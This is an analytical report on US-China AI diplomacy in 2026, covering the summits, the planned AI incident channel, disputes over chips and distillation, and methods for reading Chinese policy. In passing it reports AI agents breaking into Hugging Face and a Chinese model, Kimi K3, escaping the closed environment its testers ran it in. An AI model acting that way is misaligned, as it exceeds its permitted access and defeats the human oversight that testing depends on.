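Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. At the White House he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both side by side.

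| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on their establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

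The texts match so closely that officials probably negotiated the wording together and each side then inserted its own terms. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept calling it AI, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) doesn't use the American term.

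Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, because he dislikes the word "artificial", whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. The American title therefore does not mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss superhuman machines, which Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi fear most. It could also cause confusion, because an official in Beijing who gets a message about an "SI incident" will not know from the term alone whether it concerns a dangerous new model or a faulty chatbot.

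Both texts are about exchanging views, and neither mentions limits, inspections or shared standards. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. This may be useful for AI too, since officers would need such a link if an automated system fired by mistake.

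### Why the trade negotiators are in charge

The Foreign Ministry led China's side of the talks in 2024, and He Lifeng, who runs economic negotiations with Washington, took over in September 2026. The American lead moved from the National Security Council and the State Department to the Treasury. These choices have some practical advantages, because He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent meet often, have access to their presidents, and can make concessions that a department head could not.

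Discussing AI in the trade talks also suits Beijing's aims. Chinese officials have wanted to talk about chip controls since Geneva, and chips are easier to raise in a trade negotiation than in a meeting of safety specialists. But a simpler explanation for the arrangement is that the trade talks were the only channel between the two governments that was working well. Washington also had a reason to accept it, because Bessent had taken up the issue personally.

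The drawback is that safety now depends partly on trade relations. If a tariff dispute stops the negotiators from meeting, the AI talks may stop too, even though the danger from a runaway model would be the same.

It is also unclear which Chinese ministry will run the standing dialogue. On 24 September He Yadong of the Commerce Ministry spoke of following up through the trade mechanism. Four days later Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry spoke of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, stressed the UN's central role, and presented the dialogue as part of a relationship based on respect, fairness and equality. The two ministries may have been describing the same arrangement in their own terms, or each may want to run it.

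In either country, the lead negotiator would need help from people who can test models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists at least nine American agencies that help govern frontier AI, but none is clearly responsible for testing models, deciding on their release or conducting diplomacy with China. An executive order of June 2026 began to set up classified testing for cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. Responsibility in China is also divided among regulators, planners, the security ministries and the PLA.

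### What happened in November

In October both governments were looking for an AI agreement that the presidents could announce at their next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). On 10 November Bessent gave a speech in New York about what Washington hoped to get. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

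On Monday 16 November, at the start of the summit week, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese developers rely heavily on these rented chips to train their best models. The same day, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, and spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive circles.

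Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asked for more coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", a term the account uses only in his remarks, while Xi's refer to "artificial intelligence". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. On the same trip, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

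Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying first that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second version is much narrower, because it would let a drone choose its own target in a small operation. The first requires human involvement but doesn't specify that the human must be able to stop the action.

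The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with one, but he has said the same about AI in general since July. In 2024, by contrast, both governments reported the sentence on nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Until the Chinese government confirms Bessent's account, it is good evidence that the presidents discussed the subject but weaker evidence that they agreed on a rule.

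By early December there appeared to be no public record of the separate round of the AI dialogue due in November, nor any announcement that either government had cancelled or postponed it. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin published an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri with a caption that still listed the next round as "set for November". Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI, so the governments may have counted talks around the summit as the round. Alternatively, they may have met privately or missed the date.

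### What each government wants

Beijing has made little progress on its oldest demand, relief from American chip controls. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Nvidia's H200, a chip from the company's second tier, was still the most advanced China could buy under licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes the presidents left unresolved.

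China has bought hardly any of the H200s it is allowed to have, though. Trump said in May that Beijing had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Fudan University, and in November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". China could still sincerely object to restrictions on the best chips while refusing second-rate ones that would take customers from Huawei. But its refusal suggests that Washington could not gain much cooperation on safety by offering more H200s.

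Beijing also wants Washington to treat it as an equal. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote during the May summit that China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessments and rules that the United States defined alone. For Chinese officials, talks have some value even if they produce nothing, because they show that Washington needs China's help to manage AI.

Washington wants to prevent the misuse of powerful models and to stay ahead. In May Bessent mentioned only non-state actors. By September he had added "runaway agents", according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a report in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. Adding runaway agents brings the American agenda closer to Xi's statements about loss of control.

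The two American aims partly conflict. Bessent says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. That view gives Washington a reason to refuse any limit that would slow those laboratories, and Beijing a reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold China back.

Each side has explained the start of the talks in a way that flatters itself. Bessent said that the United States could discuss guardrails with China because the Chinese were "substantially behind us". Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators believed Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after Beijing signed up 28 partner countries in Shanghai in July. The Shanghai signing is unlikely to have prompted the talks, because the presidents had agreed to them two months earlier.

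### The dispute over distillation

The American government also accuses Chinese companies of building their models partly by copying, using a technique called distillation. Developers send a stronger model a very large number of questions and train their own model to imitate its answers. They can do this without seeing the stronger model's weights.

Shortly before the May summit, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote a White House memo alleging "industrial-scale" Chinese theft of American companies' most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an accusation that The Next Web reported that month.

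In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in November. Developers everywhere do use it, often on their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. The officials' defense does not address the charge that Chinese companies broke those terms on a very large scale.

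Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts need independent evidence, because the official's explanation supports tougher controls and the developers would prefer credit for their own work.

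The dispute makes cooperation on safety harder. If a Chinese company can copy a dangerous capability from an American model and publish the result for anyone to download, Washington's effort to keep that capability from criminals fails. American laboratories also have less reason to share their testing methods with a country whose companies they accuse of copying their models. Intellectual property was due to be near the top of the agenda in September, but the sentences on AI that the two governments published don't mention it.

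### What the experts propose

Chinese experts who wrote about the talks in May mostly favored a short agenda. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested the two countries compare methods for testing models, agree on terms, and rehearse their responses to an AI accident, either together or in parallel. Rehearsals would be a modest but useful start because officials could learn whom to call without revealing much about their models.

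Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. He wants Britain, France and Russia to join it, and China and the United States to work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries need to agree on which uses to prohibit. This would address the sentence's main weakness, which is that it covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

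Cai Cuihong wants reciprocal exchanges on incident reports, testing methods and deepfake detection. She would confine the talks to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and autonomous systems that escape control, and she warns Washington against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. She also wants developing countries to have a voice. Including them fits China's diplomacy, but more participants would make it harder to discuss sensitive information, such as a secret weakness in a country's power grid.

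Abiri thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. This is the most ambitious of the proposals, because it would move the talks from exchanging views to setting duties for companies. It would also be awkward for both governments, since the American tests are voluntary and China's binding rules are mostly about content.

Observers in both countries have similar doubts about the dialogue. Asia Society thinks that even with the presidents' support, it will be difficult to turn into a lasting process while the agencies' responsibilities are so unclear. Tsinghua CISS warned before the September summit that rivalry could overshadow the dialogue, and that Beijing was letting Washington shape many of the agenda items by not stating its own aims. California state senator Jerry McNerney has suggested that his state could go first and build trust while the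 federal government moves slowly. California is home to most of the leading American AI laboratories, but it cannot speak for the country's security agencies.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The channel differs from the Cold War "red telephone" that people often compare it to, because a government might hear about an AI incident late or not at all. Such an incident would probably begin inside a company, whereas the two governments joined by the red telephone knew whether they had launched a missile.

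Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gave an unusually specific account of the unfinished work. The state-linked commentators had spoken to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up concrete questions in November. They list several:

- **Thresholds.** The two governments have to define a "major risk" and decide which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control.
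- **Deadlines.** They need to decide how soon one side must tell the other.
- **Content.** They need to agree on what information a warning must include.
- **Consequences.** They need a response for cases where one side fails to report.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted two days before the Shenzhen meeting that public statements did not say who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert. The presidents' meeting produced no public answer to either question, and there is no public evidence yet that the channel is working.

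Two incidents in 2026 show why the thresholds matter. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. The Hugging Face break-in involved American AI agents and did no known damage in China, so it is unclear whether Washington would have had to report it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the closed environment in which British testers were running it, and Beijing might not have known about that before London did.

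Each government would also need its own companies to report first. China's emergency-response guide recommends that they do, but it is not binding and does not cover loss of control. Companies may hesitate to admit a failure if they could lose customers or a licence. A government may also be reluctant to tell a rival that one of its models has found a way into critical infrastructure. The warning could reveal the weakness to the other side's hackers before anyone has repaired it.

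## Why is it hard to tell from outside what Beijing thinks?

Whether Beijing would warn Washington about a dangerous Chinese model depends partly on how seriously its leaders take the danger. Foreigners have to infer that from official texts, experts who may only be repeating those texts, and the state's actions. The leaders argue in private, and most of what becomes public passes through censors, translators and analysts before foreigners see it.

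### What leaves the room

At a Politburo study session, an expert lectures for about 80 minutes and the leaders spend about 30 minutes on questions and discussion, according to *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore, 2020). The General Secretary normally closes with ten minutes of remarks. The state news agency Xinhua then publishes the topic, the names of the lecturers and some of those present, and parts of the closing remarks, but not the discussion.

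The session on AI in April 2025 followed this pattern. In CSET's translation of the readout, the lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, "put forth suggestions for work", and the Politburo members "engaged in discussion". Nobody outside knows what he suggested. If a member asked whether China should slow down, or complained that safety rules were hurting companies, the readout does not record it.

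Fuller texts sometimes come out much later. Xi's remarks at a November 2015 session on Marxist economics were published in August 2020, and Gore sees their release as part of an effort to push the Party back towards Marxism. The publication of an old speech can therefore reveal as much about what the leaders want now as about what they thought at the time.

Leaders' disagreements rarely reach the open press. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Howard Wang (2025) explains that leaders debate policy wording in internal channels (内部). The open media carry the wording once the leaders have reached a consensus or want to appear to have reached one. The wording is usually a fixed phrase, or *tifa* (提法), which officials repeat word for word to show loyalty.

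After the April 2025 session, provincial leaders hurried to show they agreed with Xi's priorities, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*. Their statements show that the message reached them, but are weak evidence that the leaders share Xi's view of AI.

The fixed phrases can also be ambiguous. In DigiChina's July 2026 forum, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS points out that "controllable" (可控) may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean that people stay in charge of a machine. In April 2025, Xi asked for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software, meaning products that foreign suppliers cannot cut off, and later for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. An analyst who counted both uses as worry about losing control of AI would overstate Xi's concern.

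### Who can speak, and how

Scientists use official language too, partly because it makes officials more likely to listen. *Embodied Intelligence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI that learns by acting in the physical world, usually through robots. It begins by urging China to seize the "commanding heights" of the technological revolution and a "strategic opportunity" to reshape global competition.

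Later they criticise how the state supports their field. Some projects must show quick results with little money, and officials often judge basic research as if it were product development. Zheng and his co-authors ask for steady funding and patience. They may believe what they wrote in their introduction, but they would have had a reason to write it anyway, because a request for patience sounds better when it is presented as a way to win a global competition.

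Censorship removes other views altogether. In 2019 Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway, and more recently she warned that a national online identity system would expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account (Yaqiu Wang, *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, 2026). Censors have also removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or asked whether China was becoming an "AI island", cut off from the world.

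Some criticism gets past the censors, especially when it is about job losses and scams or when the critic presents it as advice on responsible government. Foreigners therefore see plenty of argument about how to manage AI, but much less about whether the state should have so much control over it. Censorship also makes opinion polls harder to interpret. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Censorship probably explains part of that gap, but nobody can say how much, because cheap and useful products also make people optimistic.

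Company heads have reasons to be careful too. The authorities barred executives of the Chinese AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to the American company Meta, and later blocked the deal. Other founders could conclude that the state decides what AI is for. If they say nothing about policy, they may agree with it, not care about it or be afraid to object.

### What foreigners can find, and what they choose

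Foreign researchers have also lost some of their sources. On 1 April 2023, China's largest academic portal, CNKI, cut off foreign access to dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the census, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023). The portal is estimated to hold more than 90% of the country's scholarly publications. Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reports that the financial database Wind had limited foreign access and that two databases of company records, Qichacha and TianYanCha, had closed to users abroad.

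The CAC, China's internet regulator, described the CNKI suspension as temporary, pending a security review, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. In The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*, researchers said they could still work. The restrictions make it harder to check the central government's announcements than to find them. Company records, for example, can help show whether an AI supplier that calls itself private has state owners. Howard Wang adds that under Xi foreigners have lost access to archives and to the institutions that make policy, which is probably the greater loss for anyone who wants to know what officials think.

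Most foreigners cannot read the remaining material in Chinese, so they depend on what others select and translate. ETO's *Xi speaks on AI* (2025), a digest of Chinese writing on technology, labels its contents "editors' picks". The editors chose Xi's readout and an article on investors who disagreed about when robots would sell in large numbers. That is a sensible choice, but readers still cannot tell from it which views are common in China.

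Selective quotation can also distort a single document. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took its headline from less than half a sentence in a 140-page plan. The author took the brevity of the mention as a sign that the drafters probably did not grasp how important AGI was. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that the disputed Chinese term might mean only "general-purpose" AI. Euclera's English version of the plan translates the term as "general AI".

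Official translations can mislead too. In April 2025 Xi said AI could become an "international public good" (国际公共产品), which Xinhua translated as "global public good" in its English report. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk thinks the difference matters, because "global" suggests a benefit to the whole world, whereas "international" could mean good deals for countries that work with China. "International" is the correct translation, but one adjective is weak evidence that Beijing plans to favour those countries.

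Even readers of the same text can reach opposite conclusions. Matthew Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, cites Xi's call at an April 2025 session to "seize the decisive opportunity" as part of his evidence that AGI has become a policy goal. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the session concluded from the same readout that Beijing thinks it can win through adoption "instead of a race toward the elusive artificial general intelligence".

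Many people who interpret China also have a stake in what they conclude. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, has warned that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states. If Washington believes that China is racing, it has more reason to restrict the company's Chinese competitors and less reason to slow the company down. Campaigners for international limits on AI need China as a partner, and the American institute MIRI called its collection of Chinese statements "promising signals". Consultancies sell clients explanations of Beijing, and those clients may pay more for signs of change than for news that nothing has happened.

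A claim can be right even when it serves the interests of whoever makes it, so Anthropic could be right about the competition and MIRI about the signals. But readers have more reason to look for missing evidence when a conclusion suits whoever reached it.

### The reply that much is public

Beijing publishes a good deal about its policies. Howard Wang tells foreigners who find Party language impenetrable that the phrases are coded but not secret. The leaders have to publish them so that the officials who carry out policy know what it is. In March 2026 the five-year plan, the premier's work report and the papers from the planning and finance ministries gave analysts "a lot to go on", according to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Xi's own account of the thinking behind the plan, *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee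 of the Communist Party* (Xi, 2025), had come out in Chinese and English the previous October.

Some expert briefings are public too. In 2018 the computer scientist Tan Tieniu lectured the Standing Committee of China's legislature on AI, and *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) gives the full text in English. Tan told the legislators that general AI was still in its starting phase and warned that speculators could create a bubble. Seven years later he was warning about overcapacity and bad debts, so outsiders can trace his worry about waste over a long period. However, the legislature has much less power than the Politburo.

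American policy can be hard to read as well. Courts, companies, researchers and campaign groups all influence it, and Yaqiu Wang notes that they often disagree. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding with China on military AI in two different ways. A Chinese analyst would have to guess which version Trump had in mind and whether it would last.

But the two countries are hard to read for different reasons. In the United States, the losing side in a dispute can talk to journalists, testify to Congress or sue, so outsiders often learn that there was a dispute. In China, the losing side usually repeats the winning side's language. The reply therefore applies best to what Beijing has decided, which is mostly public. It applies less well to how firmly the leaders believe in a policy and what they would give up for it. A foreign government needs to know both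 before it relies on a safety agreement.

### Did Zheng Nanning influence the five-year plan?

Qian calls Zheng's briefing the most direct example of Chinese scientists influencing the country's leaders. In their paper, Zheng and his co-authors discuss all four technologies that the 2026 plan names alongside general AI: multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence (many machines working together). They also describe combining generative and embodied AI as an effective route to general AI. But the order of events seems to support Qian's claim less when events before the briefing are included.

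| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2017 | The State Council sets goals for swarm intelligence in its AI plan |
| 2024 | The Chinese Academy of Engineering funds a project by Zheng on strategy for generative and embodied AI |
| March 2025 | The government names embodied AI as a future industry in its annual work report |
| April 2025 | Zheng briefs the Politburo |
| July 2025 | Zheng and his co-authors submit their paper |
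| March 2026 | The five-year plan includes embodied AI, swarm intelligence and general AI |

The case does show that the leaders listened to a scientist who thinks machines need to interact with the physical world to become intelligent. He had at least two ways to reach officials, the briefing and the academy's advisory project, and both came early enough to affect the plan. But there are several other explanations for the match:

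- **The policy came first.** Embodied AI was in the government's work report the month before Zheng spoke. He and his co-authors cite that report as evidence that the state already supported their field.
- **The words were old.** DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan has swarm intelligence among the goals for both 2020 and 2030.
- **The Party chose a lecturer who agreed with it.** Party staff vet the speaker and the content, and the ChinaTalk contributor says there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. In that account, the organisers want an expert to deliver what Xi expects, not to change his mind.
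- **Other scientists had similar ideas.** Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, for example, spoke in 2025 about groups of agents that produce collective intelligence.
- **The leaders had practical reasons.** In Euclera's version of the plan, the government wants embodied AI in "sectors facing labor shortages or high-risk working conditions". An ageing country could want robots without any theory of intelligence.

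Finding an idea in the plan that few people besides Zheng hold would be better evidence of his influence. He and his co-authors recommend "three-domain" large models, which combine information, physical action and reasoning, but the plan's chapters on AI do not mention them.

A closer match comes from 2017, when the State Council's plan included "hybrid enhanced intelligence" and Zheng published a paper, as lead author, titled *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*. Even so, he and the drafters could have taken the term from the same discussions.

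A lecturer's own testimony would help show whether a lecture affected policy, but it would not be conclusive. Zhang Li, an education official who lectured the Politburo in 2006, believed his talk had affected policy because the state later increased subsidies for poor rural students. He may have been right, or the increase may already have been planned. The text of Zheng's lecture or an early draft of the plan would be much stronger evidence. Without either, it seems most likely that the briefing reinforced a preference the leaders already had.

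### How to read Chinese policy

Analysts usually start by judging how much authority a text carries. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) sorts Chinese media into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative sources, drawing on the work of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst. Columns in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, are a much poorer guide to policy than a State Council notice. Formal directives from the Party leadership and the State Council rank highest because they carry the authority of the whole central leadership, according to *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, which analyses almost 5,000 of them from 1978 to 2017.

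Ranking texts this way keeps a reader from mistaking an outspoken professor's views for the government's. It fails when the most authoritative text is also the vaguest. In the five-year plan, the government promises "extraordinary measures" to make China less dependent on foreign technology but does not explain them. Trivium China found a clue in a newspaper of the Central Party School, where an article compared the measures to American and European laws that subsidise chipmaking. Readers may therefore have to use a lower-ranking text to understand a higher one, without knowing whether the lower-ranking text's author had inside knowledge.

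Another method is to compare official texts from different years. The ChinaTalk contributor compared the readouts of the 2018 and 2025 sessions on AI and found that practical applications had become far more prominent. Xi had also become more specific about safety, asking for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. Because Xinhua writes these readouts in much the same way each time, a change is likely to be deliberate.

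Comparing a draft with the final text can also show late changes. The final version of the rule on recommendation algorithms, for example, added the competition regulator and a ban on monopolistic practices. But officials may publish a draft only after making the main decisions, as they did with the five-year plan.

Comparing a document with the wrong earlier text can also mislead analysts. The State Council had set targets for agents the August before the plan. Yet Trivium China treated the plan's mention of agents as proof that Beijing responds to new technology with startling speed, since agents had become popular only in the previous few months.

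Tracking individual officials can reveal things that official texts leave out. After the April 2025 session, the newsletter Sinocism noted that General He Weidong, a Politburo member, was missing from the television footage, and took this as another sign that he was in trouble. The authorities announced his expulsion from the Party that October. The inference was correct, but it concerned the army rather than AI.

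Appointments can be ambiguous too. Gao Wen and Zheng, the only two experts known to have briefed the Politburo on AI, have both written about its dangers. The ChinaTalk contributor takes this as a good sign for safety. But Gao also runs a laboratory with military ties, and Zheng is an expert on robots, so the leaders could have chosen them for other reasons.

Budgets are useful evidence of officials' priorities because money spent on one thing cannot be spent on another. A large, lasting budget for testing dangerous models would be better evidence of concern than speeches. But official totals often combine many things, as the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan did, and outsiders cannot see secret spending.

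The strongest evidence is usually an act in which the government gives up something it values. A leader who does not care about safety can still give a speech about it, but is much less likely to delay a successful Chinese model. Even so, the same act may serve several purposes. The owners of Manus lost a deal when the authorities blocked its sale, but the authorities cited national security, and the decision probably had more to do with keeping technology in China than with AI safety. The motive for the draft export controls of October 2026 is also unclear.

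### How much should a speech or an act change an estimate?

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new information, shows why an act that requires sacrifice should count as stronger evidence of Beijing's views than a speech. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that China's leaders would make real sacrifices for AI safety. Then Xi gives a speech about the dangers of AI. The analyst thinks he would be 90% likely to give it if the leaders would make such sacrifices, and 60% likely if they would not, since the speech also helps China's reputation. Later the government does something that requires a sacrifice, such as delaying an important model. The analyst thinks this was 50% likely if the leaders would make real sacrifices for safety, and 10% likely if they would not.

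It is easiest to follow the arithmetic by imagining 1,000 possible leaderships.

1. At the start, 300 of them would accept costs and 700 would not.
2. Of the 300, 90% give the speech, which makes 270. Of the 700, 60% give it, which makes 420. The probability is now 270 ÷ (270 + 420), or **39%**.
3. Of the 270, 50% take the costly act, which makes 135. Of the 420, 10% take it, which makes 42. The probability is now 135 ÷ (135 + 42), or **76%**.

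The speech changes the estimate slightly because leaders who would make sacrifices are only one and a half times as likely to give it as leaders who would not. They are five times as likely to carry out the act. How much the estimate changes depends on this ratio, not on how dramatic the evidence looks. The third step also assumes that giving the speech does not itself change how likely either kind of leadership is to act.

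The result depends heavily on the guesses:

| Change to the guesses | After the speech | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 76% |
| The analyst starts at 10% | 14% | 45% |
| The analyst starts at 60% | 69% | 92% |
| The speech is 90% likely either way | 30% | 68% |
| The act is 40% likely even if the leaders would not accept costs | 39% | 45% |

Two careful analysts who start at 10% and 60% will therefore still be far apart after seeing the same speech and the same act. This may be one reason people who know China well continue to disagree. An act with another plausible motive, such as the draft export controls, moves the estimate by only six points (last row), even though it may be just as expensive.

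Repetition can also mislead an analyst. If ten provincial leaders repeat Xi's warning, their statements should add almost nothing to the original speech, because they all come from one source and officials would repeat the phrase whatever they believed. An analyst who treats each statement as independent evidence, as strong as the speech itself, would raise the probability from 30% to 96%.

The absence of a costly act is also evidence. If a speech is not followed by a costly act, 135 of the 270 leaderships that would accept costs remain, along with 378 of the 420 that would not. The probability that the leadership would accept costs falls to 26%, slightly lower than before the speech. That conclusion is fair only if the government had an occasion to act and foreigners would have noticed if it did. If officials quietly told a company to hold back a dangerous model, an outside analyst might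 count their silence as evidence that they did not care.
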